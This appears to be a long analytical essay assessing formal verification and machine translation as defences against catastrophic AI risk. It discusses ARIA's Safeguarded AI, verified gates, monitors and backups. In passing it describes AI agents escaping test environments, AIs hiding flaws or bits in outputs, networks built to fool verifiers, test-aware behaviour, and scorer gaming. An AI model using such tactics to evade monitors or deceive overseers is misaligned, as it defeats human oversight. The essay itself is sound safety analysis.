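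Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, thinks this is the start of a chaotic period. But in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he expects new software to have fewer flaws because developers will use the same AI tools on it before release. That would help, but a search for flaws cannot show that none are left. Even the repaired versions of PHP turned out to have a related flaw.

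A proof could rule out a whole class of flaws if it covered the circumstances in which they occur. One of the PHP flaws appears when the program runs out of memory and later treats half-finished data as valid. Proofs about programs often assume that memory never runs out, as the zlib theorem does, so even a verified PHP might have had this flaw.

### How much software could people verify?

*Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel has more than 90,000 lines of Rust, about 0.2 percent of its code. That implies a total of about 45 million lines. Verifying them all would take about 100,000 person-years at the effort per line that seL4 required, and even a fivefold reduction would still leave 20,000 person-years of work.

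Klaus and her colleagues started with a small but exposed part of this code in Binder, the system that Android apps on more than three billion devices use to communicate with the phone's services. They proved that the code that reads incoming data never crashes and always returns either a valid object or an error, whatever bytes an app sends. But the proof covers only this part of Binder, and the team had to rewrite some of that code because Aeneas could not translate it.

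Verified cryptography and file-reading code could plausibly be common within a few years, while a fully verified Linux looks very far off. De Moura hopes that developers will rebuild the most important software layer by layer, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, databases and compilers. People would then have to install the rebuilt software. PHP 8.1 and older versions will never get an official fix for the October flaws, and websites that keep running those versions would not be protected by a verified replacement.

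AI is adding unverified code very quickly. De Moura mentions that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000, and nobody has proved it correct. He also warns that someone who tampered with an AI could make it plant subtle flaws in everything it writes. An AI with bad goals of its own could do the same. A proof helps because it holds whatever the author's motives, but the AI could still hide a flaw in something the specification leaves out. For example, a program might compute every answer correctly but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker could work out the key by timing the program.

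### What attackers could still do

Even if a power company's software had no flaws, an AI could break in by tricking an employee into revealing a password, finding a badly configured server, or exploiting a hardware fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has four independent ways in, including a software flaw, each with a 50 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 94 percent. Perfect software would reduce this only to about 88 percent.

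This calculation, in which verification barely helps, covers only a single target. Tricking employees takes separate work at each company, while one flaw in a widely used program can give an attacker access to millions of computers at once, as nearly happened with PHP. If a catastrophe requires an AI to take over a large part of the world's computers before people can respond, removing shared software flaws could make that much harder. It would do little against an AI that needs only one well-chosen target or can persuade people on a large scale.

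One objection raised beneath asr's post is that the builders of a dangerous AI might not use such tools. This is a fair objection when the aim is to keep an AI inside the computer it runs on. Several AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, and a proof would have ruled out the fault only if it lay in verified software and broke the specification, not if someone had given the agent too much network access. But the objection does not apply to protecting other people's computers, because a bank or a power company can install verified software without any AI developer's cooperation.

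## Proving that an AI system is safe

The strongest claim for theorem provers is that they could keep general AI under control. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that people should deploy a powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. A proof checker can also be very small, and one for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, can be written in 300 lines of Python.

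### Hardware that demands a proof

The plan builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it will meet a specification when run, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would add tamper-resistant hardware that runs only programs with such a proof. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make those chips.

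In one example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under the plan, they would have to get past all four of these barriers: the design software would not produce a virus without a proof that it was harmless, the chips would not run uncertified AI, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the sequence, and the drones would not fly.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful methods during training, and other AI systems to then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs. The deployed AI would usually be this code rather than a network, because networks are too messy inside to verify.

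They also argue that proof is the only way to guarantee safety. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that if a safety property does not follow from a set of axioms, there is some situation consistent with the axioms in which the property fails. A powerful AI might find that situation and exploit it. But the theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, so a system could be safe even though its shortest proof is too long for anyone to find. A proof also covers only the attacks that the axioms describe. For example, a proof that nobody can pick a lock does not show that nobody can drill through the door.

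### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader scheme with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier provides either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

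Suppose an AI controls the heater in a building's hot-water tank and decides every minute whether the heater should be on. The world model could consist of three claims:

- With the heater on, the water warms by at most 3 °C a minute.
- With the heater off, the water does not warm.
- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C.

The specification is that the water never exceeds 70 °C. Engineers enforce it with a gate between the AI and the heater. The gate lets the heater run for the next minute only if the thermometer reads 66 °C or less.

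If the thermometer reads 66 °C, the water is at most 67 °C, so a minute of heating takes it to at most 70 °C. At higher readings the heater stays off and the water does not warm. This proves that if the water starts at or below 70 °C, it never goes above 70 °C.

The proof would hold even if the AI had billions of weights and was trying to boil the water, because the proof depends only on the gate. This is the proponents' main answer to the objection that large networks are impossible to analyse. They would check each output or plan rather than the network.

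The world model can be vague and still be useful, as long as everything that really happens falls within the range it allows. It does not need to predict the exact temperature, as Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, stresses in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The specification is a weak point even here, because it does not require the water to be hot. The bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease grow in lukewarm water, so a controller that rarely turned on the heater could satisfy the specification and still make people ill.

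The world model may also be wrong. A faulty switch could keep the heater on even when the gate sets it to off. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that checks the model against what happens, and a backup system that can take over. If the water warmed with the heater supposedly off, the backup could cut power to the whole tank.

They also suggest limiting how long a guarantee lasts. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step is a minute, this lower bound is about 99.9 percent for a day but only 59 percent for a year.

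### What would the parts be for a general assistant?

The same three parts become much harder to write down for a chatbot, or for a machine that makes DNA to order.

| Part | Hot-water tank | General assistant | DNA synthesis machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How fast the water warms and how accurate the thermometer is | How people will understand and use any answer | What any DNA sequence could do to people |
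| Specification | The water never exceeds 70 °C | No answer causes harm | No sequence helps to cause a pandemic |
| Verifier's task | Compare a reading with a limit | Bound the consequences of each answer | Bound the effects of each sequence |

Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Explaining which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed protects most readers but could help a poisoner. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an assistant never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

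Engineers could choose something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a strong optimiser may find ways to improve the measure without improving what it stands for. For example, an assistant could reduce complaints by talking people out of complaining.

Ammann agrees that guarantees are not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. This is a large concession, because most people use general AI through chatbots. She proposes containing a powerful AI and using it only for tasks that people can model well, such as managing an electrical grid or a supply chain. Together, many such applications could cover a lot of useful work, but each would need its own guarantee.

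Containment also has to deal with hidden messages. An hour of heater control involves 60 on-or-off choices, so an AI could encode up to 60 bits in a safe schedule. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, for example the single cheapest safe schedule. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which limits it to one bit, like the provability oracle.

### Could a machine refuse to make a dangerous virus?

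Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof of this kind is far out of reach. He writes that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years of simulated time. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

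A simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

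Ammann replies that a guarantee does not require a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs, which is far more manageable than a whole body. The test would also reject some harmless or useful sequences, including some gene therapies, but that is acceptable for a conservative rule.

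This answers the claim that only a full simulation would be enough, but it does not show that the smaller task is feasible. The proof needs a limit that holds for every pair of proteins, including rare variants of human proteins, so a program that usually predicts correctly whether two proteins interact is not enough. DNA can also be dangerous without coding for a virus that enters human cells. It might code for a toxin, for example, or for a virus that destroys crops. Ammann acknowledges that her full proposal, which includes a stock of antibodies against possible threats, is too hard for current technology.

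A more modest specification would avoid most of the biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, and a commenter on Dickson's post complains that he ignored this narrower aim. Software could compare every order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could verify that software like any other program. The machine would not make smallpox but might make a new virus that was not on the list. Customers might also order harmless-looking fragments from several machines and join them, unless the specification covered that too.

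### How large a network can people verify?

For some networks, a gate is not enough. If a self-driving car's network misreads a road sign, there may be no independent source to check the reading against. In such cases, researchers try to prove properties of the network itself. A typical property is robustness, which means, for example, that no small change to the pixels in a picture of a stop sign will change the network's answer.

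One method, interval analysis, calculates a range for every neuron's output. Suppose a network takes a number x between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2x − 1, another computes 1 − 2x, and each replaces a negative result with 0. The network then adds the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum.

The true maximum is 1, because whenever one neuron's output is positive, the other's is 0. A verifier can compute this maximum by treating x below ½ and x above ½ as separate cases. But each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases, just as each extra person doubled the number of attendance lists in the SAT example. Verifiers for larger networks therefore have to balance precision against running time.

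Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in the sixth, which had 16 regular and nine extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The seventh, in Lisbon in 2026, again compared tools for speed and for how well they cope with larger problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One of the larger networks in the competition's problem sets has been VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The questions about it concern small changes to pixels, which is very far from asking whether an AI would harm anyone.

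Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. He also warns against treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact. For example, in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

Someone could exploit this. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order of its calculations, and use them to mislead a verifier. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident, but a saboteur or a deceptive AI could add one. Like Lean's kernel, a verifier that handles accidental errors may still fail under deliberate attack.

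Ammann agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that large models are mostly intractable, but she does not consider this a central objection, because her approach makes no guarantees about their weights. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she explains that she hopes to use "neural certificates" for controllers that contain smaller networks. A ball rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so it must come to rest, even if nobody can calculate its path. Engineers look for a similar quantity that always falls as a power grid returns to a stable state. An AI could do the hard work of finding this quantity, and a simpler program could check it.

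Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by turning networks into code, but this may not work for every skill. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but cannot write down how she recognises her mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Pruning experiments by Michaud, Tegmark and a colleague also suggest a limit, since the researchers found no separate set of Python neurons to extract from a small language model. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need to be fully general before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, which could be too late, so they would rather have a second AI study the first one's network.

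### The part that evidence has to supply

Formal verification helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used it to check the lander's software for internal faults, but, as Dickson points out, they had no proof that the landing would succeed. He cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

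A safety proof can also stop applying. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's objection that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a minor worry for a water tank or a power grid, because new physics rarely changes predictions about everyday conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require an AI to stay within conditions where existing theories are known to be accurate. The objection is stronger for an AI that can discover new physics, and Ammann does not claim that her approach would contain such an AI. Ordinary changes are more likely to make a proof inapplicable. For example, the tank's proof would no longer apply if somebody replaced the heater with one twice as powerful.

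People must also know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson notes that a DNA synthesis machine could have a hidden defect or back door, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would make it harder to swap in a different system, but people would then have to trust the hardware.

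A safety case addresses these gaps because it is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The tank's safety case might include the proof about the gate, measurements of how fast the heater works and tests of the backup switch. If the gate and the backup each fail one time in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail together one time in a million. The failures would not be independent if a single lightning strike could destroy both.

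A safety case can also rest on testing alone, but it is then weaker. A self-driving car that fails on average once in a million miles still has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so a clean record over that distance does not establish that the car fails less often. Dalrymple and colleagues note that conditions may also change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. An even bigger problem is an AI that recognises a test and behaves well only during it. A proof about a gate does not depend on the AI behaving the same way in tests and in use.

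The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether its conditions still hold. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection, in a comment on Ammann's reply, that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration, a complaint that is harder to answer.

### What ARIA has tried

The main attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British research agency ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) started in 2024. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its first director. ARIA originally wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like the ones people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation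 for the machine learning, and to fund demonstrations in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

The programme has since changed direction, and Ammann, who took over as director, gives two reasons in its revised thesis of May 2026. General AI had improved faster than expected, so the £18 million went instead towards tools that any capable AI could use to write models and proofs. Timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA had hoped to show a safer alternative to releasing powerful models through a general chat service. But according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

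ARIA therefore cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity. In a funding call that closed on July 1, 2026, it invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. The programme's near-term goal is now similar to that of the zlib and SymCrypt projects. Ammann still wants to move on to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, using a main controller, a monitor and a backup.

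The first round of physical projects continued. In one that ARIA highlights, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how the chains operate and identified promising uses for AI. This is useful work on world models, but it does not meet Hatfield-Dodds's challenge because the project has not yet produced an AI that manages a supply chain under a proven guarantee.

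The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its plan depends on AI agents being able to do most of the modelling and proving without people having to trust them blindly. People would still have to review the world models and specifications, and Ammann says it is an open question how much AI that may not be reliable or aligned can help them.

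## Machine translation and the risk of catastrophe

Machine translation can reduce the danger from general AI only indirectly, by helping people cooperate. It can make limits on AI easier to agree on, and it might also prevent a misreading that starts a war or let researchers share safety work across a language barrier. asr called only for software that translates as well as a bilingual person who is not very bright.

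### From sentence pairs to language models

In 2011 most translation software was statistical. Engineers collected millions of sentence pairs, for example from parliaments that publish their debates in two languages. A program counted how often each phrase in one language appeared opposite each phrase in the other. It then looked for the translation with the highest product of two scores, one for how well its phrases matched the original and one for how common its wording was in ordinary text.

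In the French sentence "L'avocat est mûr", "mûr" means ripe and "avocat" can mean either lawyer or avocado. If "avocat" was translated as "lawyer" in 90 percent of the sentence pairs and as "avocado" in 10 percent, but "the avocado is ripe" was a hundred times as common in English as "the lawyer is ripe", then "lawyer" would score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "avocado" would score 0.1 × 100 = 10. The program would correctly choose "avocado". If the only clue that "avocat" meant avocado were in the previous paragraph, the program would probably choose "lawyer", because it worked on a few words at a time.

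From about 2016, companies replaced the counts with neural networks that read a whole sentence before translating it. (The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on translation.) These networks still learned from sentence pairs. A language model instead learns mainly from ordinary text in many languages, and engineers can then fine-tune it on translations. It can use a whole document as context and follow instructions such as "keep this letter formal".

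Some engineers add reinforcement learning, with an automatic scorer rating the model's translations. Others do no further training. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, describe an entry built entirely from general models. They ask a model to translate a text, then improve its translation seven times. A second model judges every pair of the eight versions, and the one with the most wins becomes the final translation. The second model sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, because models used as judges tend to favour one position.

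### How people and machines score a translation

The main public test is an annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which bilingual raters judged translations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100.

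Raters disagree a lot about how good a translation is. For *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, ten annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points on average. If such differences were independent, averaging 400 ratings would reduce the error to about 0.8 points. WMT can therefore compare whole systems fairly well even though a single rating is unreliable. It groups systems together when the difference between them is too small to trust.

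Averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin script. The task required Cyrillic, and when a few systems used Latin, raters marked every word in some passages as an error. Elsewhere they overlooked words that do not exist. A researcher who rescored 40 Serbian documents also marked passages that were unusually natural and idiomatic. The system with the most such passages was in the middle of the official ranking.

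Automatic scoring is cheaper, but the older methods no longer work well on good translations. Wu and colleagues measured them with Kendall's τ, which is

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

A scorer that agrees perfectly with human raters gets 1, and guessing gets about 0. On English-to-Chinese translations from WMT's 2025 round, the best older method got 0.05, which means it ranked roughly 53 percent of pairs correctly. The best language-model judges got about 0.23 for Chinese and 0.31 for Russian. The human scores may be partly responsible for these low results, because the correlation between different raters was only 0.23 for Chinese, and a scorer cannot agree closely with raters who disagree with each other.

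### Specialised translators against general models

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was the best system of 2025 in human evaluation. It was in the top group of machine systems for 14 of the 16 language pairs. Automatic scoring had instead put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised translator, first for every language pair but one. The table shows human scores for six languages in which automatic scoring ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because each language had its own raters.

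| From English into | Best machine | Human translation | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Chinese | 88.4 (Algharb) | 82.1 | 88.2 |
| Japanese | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 89.2 | 79.9 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 87.5 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 78.5 | 3.2 |
| Maasai | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 9.6 | 4.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's makers trained it with reinforcement learning against automatic scorers similar to those WMT used. Kocmi and colleagues think this may explain the gap. The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such scorers to choose among their own translations. The most extreme result was for Egyptian Arabic, where many systems instead wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.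 Scorers that don't check the language of a translation would probably miss this mistake. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a strong translator into Russian, Chinese and several other languages.

Specialised translators and general models also overlap. Most of the teams that entered in 2025 used language models, usually by fine-tuning them, so many of the specialised translators began as general models.

The organisers made the 2026 test harder and, according to Kocmi (2026) in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, planned to have people rate every system instead of dropping the weakest by automatic score. In the resulting data, raters marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and called 49 percent of them major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). Some of those systems are weak, so the total does not measure how well the best ones perform. According to *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere,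 the top systems have mostly solved an expanded version of the 2024 test, but the 2026 test is much harder.

Automatic judges again put general models near the top in 2026. In the ranking from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), GPT-5.5 and two other strong general systems did consistently well. Human-corrected machine translations came first, while translations people wrote from scratch came in the middle. The judge may give higher scores to polished work, or lower scores to the freer choices people make when translating from scratch.

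Tencent's own tests suggest that a small translation model can come close to the largest general models. On the 2026 test set, its new 30-billion-weight translator scored 85.6, against 89.5 for GPT-6.1-Sol and 92.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, both of which reason before they answer. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two judges. With a different judge, the three scores were much closer, at 81.1, 81.7 and 83.5. Microsoft's ordinary translation service scored about 67 with either scoring method.

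### Have machines met the 2011 standard?

Machine translators have met asr's standard for written text in widely used languages. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat professional human translation for 10 of the 16 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's human translations do not necessarily get the careful editing of a sworn translation or a published book. That matters for a claim that machines are better than the best human translators, but the person asr had in mind translates much less well than a professional.

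Machine translation does not meet this standard in every language. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations into Maasai largely unusable, and several systems answered in Swahili, an unrelated language. The Maasai scores are hard to interpret, because the human translation also scored below 10 points and the correlation between raters was only 0.17. Translations into Icelandic and Estonian were much better, but human translators were still clearly ahead. Tencent's comparison left out the three smallest languages in the 2026 test, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi.

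The best systems are also uneven. In 2025, for most passages, at least one system produced an almost perfect translation, but the top system for a language often scored below 90 on a given passage. Tencent examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found that 21 percent left something out or added something. Its new model reduced that share by 74 percent, to between 5 and 6 percent. That rate is good enough for a shopper reading reviews but high for an ultimatum, where leaving out a "not" could reverse the meaning.

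### Drexler's argument that translation is safe

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a translator need not be dangerous, even at a superintelligent level. He uses translation as an example in a wider theory in which many AI services do the work people expect from a single general agent.

His argument is that translation is a bounded task, which ends once the system has turned a text into a translation. Nothing in the task requires the system to acquire money or computers, or to stop people from switching it off. This seems right for a translator that handles one document at a time, but less clearly so for an assistant that has access to a diplomat's mailbox and translates whatever arrives, because that assistant can also act.

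Drexler accepts that translation benefits from wide knowledge of the world. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" into French, a translator has to choose between "il" for the trophy and "elle" for the suitcase. Grammar allows either, so the translator has to know that a suitcase must be bigger than what it holds. Translating chemistry papers or peace treaties takes far more knowledge. Drexler would not try to restrict that knowledge, because he thinks people can limit a system's purpose without limiting its knowledge.

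The weakest step in Drexler's argument is the one from narrow purpose to safety. A system with wide knowledge and a narrow purpose is safe only while it keeps that purpose. Users have got Google Translate to chat, which shows that a language model instructed to translate can still do other things. Somebody who copies its weights can also fine-tune it for a different job. Drexler's argument therefore applies to a translator in its intended use, but mostly leaves out what other people could make from the same model.

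The remaining premise is that high intelligence does not imply broad goals. Drexler thinks that optimising a system strongly for one task constrains it, because anything that does not help with the task is a waste. The 2010 argument about unfriendly AI assumed a powerful agent that already had goals in the world. If training rewards only good translations, there is no obvious reason for such goals to appear. But training rewards whatever the scorer rates highly, and Shy-hunyuan-MT's results show that this can differ from what people prefer, although in that case the difference led only to worse translations.

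### Could a translator shade a message?

A translator can do harm while doing only its task. The French verb "demander" means "to ask", but "we request", "we ask" and "we call for" are all defensible translations in some contexts, and each has a different tone. If a letter has twenty sentences and each has four acceptable translations, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, acceptable versions of the letter. The choice among them carries 40 bits of information, compared with one bit for the provability oracle's answer. A translator could make every sentence slightly more hostile without making a clear error, and no proof checker can reject the result.

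This might happen in several ways. An AI with goals of its own might do it deliberately, though Drexler thinks translation does not require that kind of agent. A company might train its translator on customer satisfaction, and customers might prefer softer messages. Drexler also warns that optimising advice for its results favours manipulating the person who receives it. The simplest case is a government tampering with an ordinary translator that its rival uses.

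The defence is also simple, because the reader can keep the original, run it through machine translators from several companies and ask a person to check any passage where the translations differ. If each of three translators had a one-in-five chance of missing a distortion, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Models trained on similar text will share some mistakes, so the true figure would be higher. A human translator should still read all of a letter between heads of government.

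### Messages between governments in a crisis

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in one country and attacks the power grid of another. The first government might have a few hours to convince the second that nobody ordered the attack, and a poor translation could make that harder.

The Moscow–Washington hotline was designed for a similar problem. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link the next year. It carried written messages rather than voice calls because the negotiators thought spontaneous speech was more likely to be misunderstood. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated.

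This arrangement guards against a slanted translation, because the reader chooses the translator and has the original. It helped during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin warned that his country might take action, "including military". Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in the room in Washington and read the Russian text himself to check that it contained the word "military".

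A machine could have produced a second translation for Thompson in seconds. It would have been less help with another misunderstanding that week, which arose even though every word was correct. The American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, and were told "Comrade Kosygin". When they used that form, the Soviets wondered whether President Johnson was making fun of them.

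Moscow and Washington also had expert translators waiting by the machine. Better software would probably help more where nobody has arranged for translators, such as between two coastguard ships, or between a small country's computer emergency team and a foreign AI company. But WMT's 2025 test used news, stories, social media posts, conversations, speech and school exercises. It contained no ultimatums or military messages, so even the best scores are only indirect evidence of how well software would translate in a crisis.

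### The "mokusatsu" reply

The most famous case of a translation that supposedly led to catastrophe is from July 1945. The Allies had demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, and on July 28 Prime Minister Kantarō Suzuki told reporters that his government would "mokusatsu" it. The word can mean to withhold comment or to ignore something with contempt. English-language reports used the harsher meaning, and on August 6 the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

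There are good reasons to doubt that a better translation of Suzuki's statement would have saved the city. In the same statement, he dismissed the declaration as having no great value and promised to fight on to a successful end, so he probably did not mean only "no comment". The American order to use the bomb as soon as weather permitted after about August 3 was also dated July 25, three days before he spoke. American leaders wanted Japan to accept the declaration before they would call off the attack, and "no comment" would not have been an acceptance.

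A good translator could add a note that Suzuki's word has two meanings, but it could not determine which one he intended, if he had settled on one. He was addressing a divided government, an army that opposed surrender, and the Allies at once, and an ambiguous word may have suited him.

Ambiguity in translation can sometimes help to end a crisis. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter, killing its pilot, and landed on the island of Hainan, where China held the American crew of 24. The American ambassador wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the death. Chinese state media used a phrase close to a deep apology, while the American government insisted that it had not apologised. China released the crew. Software that gave both publics the same precise translation might have made the release harder to achieve.

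### Treaties and shared safety research

Treaty negotiators already have interpreters and lawyers who compare the text in each language word by word. Machine translation is therefore most likely to help small delegations, which could read every draft on the day it appears, and officials outside the negotiations, who could follow the talks.

Machine translation would not resolve ambiguities that exist because governments disagree. In 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel's withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text, "des territoires occupés", is usually read as "from *the* occupied territories", meaning all of them. Governments have argued about the difference ever since. The Council's members already disagreed about how far Israel should withdraw, and the vaguer English wording allowed them to vote for the same resolution.

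Sharing safety research between China and the West looks more promising, because researchers on both sides want to avoid accidents. Chinese is also one of the languages machines translate best. In WMT's 2025 tests, ten systems scored higher than the human translation from English into Chinese. WMT did not test Chinese into English that year, the direction most Western readers need, but Tencent's tests on other texts suggest that good systems translate well both ways.

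But language may not be the main obstacle. Chinese AI researchers routinely publish in English, and researchers from both China and the United States contributed to *The Singapore Consensus*, which is in English. Machine translation would probably help Western readers most with untranslated Chinese material, such as draft standards, company policies and local regulations. It cannot help with research that companies keep secret, which may include the findings most relevant to catastrophe.

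### What better translation did for trade

The clearest measured effect of machine translation on dealings between countries comes from online shopping. In 2014 eBay introduced its own system to translate searches and product titles for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu compared American sales to those countries with American sales to countries where the translation had not changed. In a 2019 paper, they estimated that the system increased exports on the platform by about 11 percent.

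The size of the effect is surprising because eBay was only replacing an older translation tool with a somewhat better one. The increase was larger for products with long titles and for inexperienced buyers, as one would expect if language had been the obstacle. This is good evidence that modest improvements in translation can change what people do.

The eBay result supports the idea that translation helps people who already want to cooperate, but it does not measure whether translation makes anyone want to. A buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen, and little prevents it once they understand each other. But two governments racing to build general AI may understand each other perfectly and still not want to stop. Trade might make them more reluctant to fight, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914.

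### Quarrels over interests, and other users

The strongest reason to doubt that better translation would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe is that states mostly quarrel over interests. The United States and Britain have had serious disputes despite sharing a language, while the members of the European Union cooperate in 24 official languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wording decides the outcome of one dangerous crisis in twenty, and that better translation would prevent disaster in half of those cases. The risk from such crises would fall by only 2.5 percent, though that would still be worthwhile because machine translation costs almost nothing.

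Machine translation also helps people who want to do harm. Somebody looking for instructions to make a weapon can search in more languages, though this adds little if they have a general chatbot. Translation probably helps propagandists more. A government that once needed native speakers for each audience can now write a message once and send it in a hundred languages. Tencent's new translators cover 102 languages, and the smallest has 1.8 billion weights, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. In a crisis, machine translation would spread false rumours across borders as easily as official reassurances.

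Machine translation also helps intelligence agencies, which collect far more foreign text than their linguists can read. A tool that translates between Mandarin and Uyghur can help a patient talk to a doctor or help the police read private messages. The effect is more mixed between rival states. An agency that reads more of a rival's documents may find secrets to steal, but it may also find that the rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI, which would make the agency's own government more willing to comply.

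## Harm that narrow tools can do

A tool can do great harm without being general or self-modifying. For example, asr wrote in *What would defuse unfriendly AI?* that a fast method for satisfiability would be very disruptive. Such a method would break nearly all modern cryptography.

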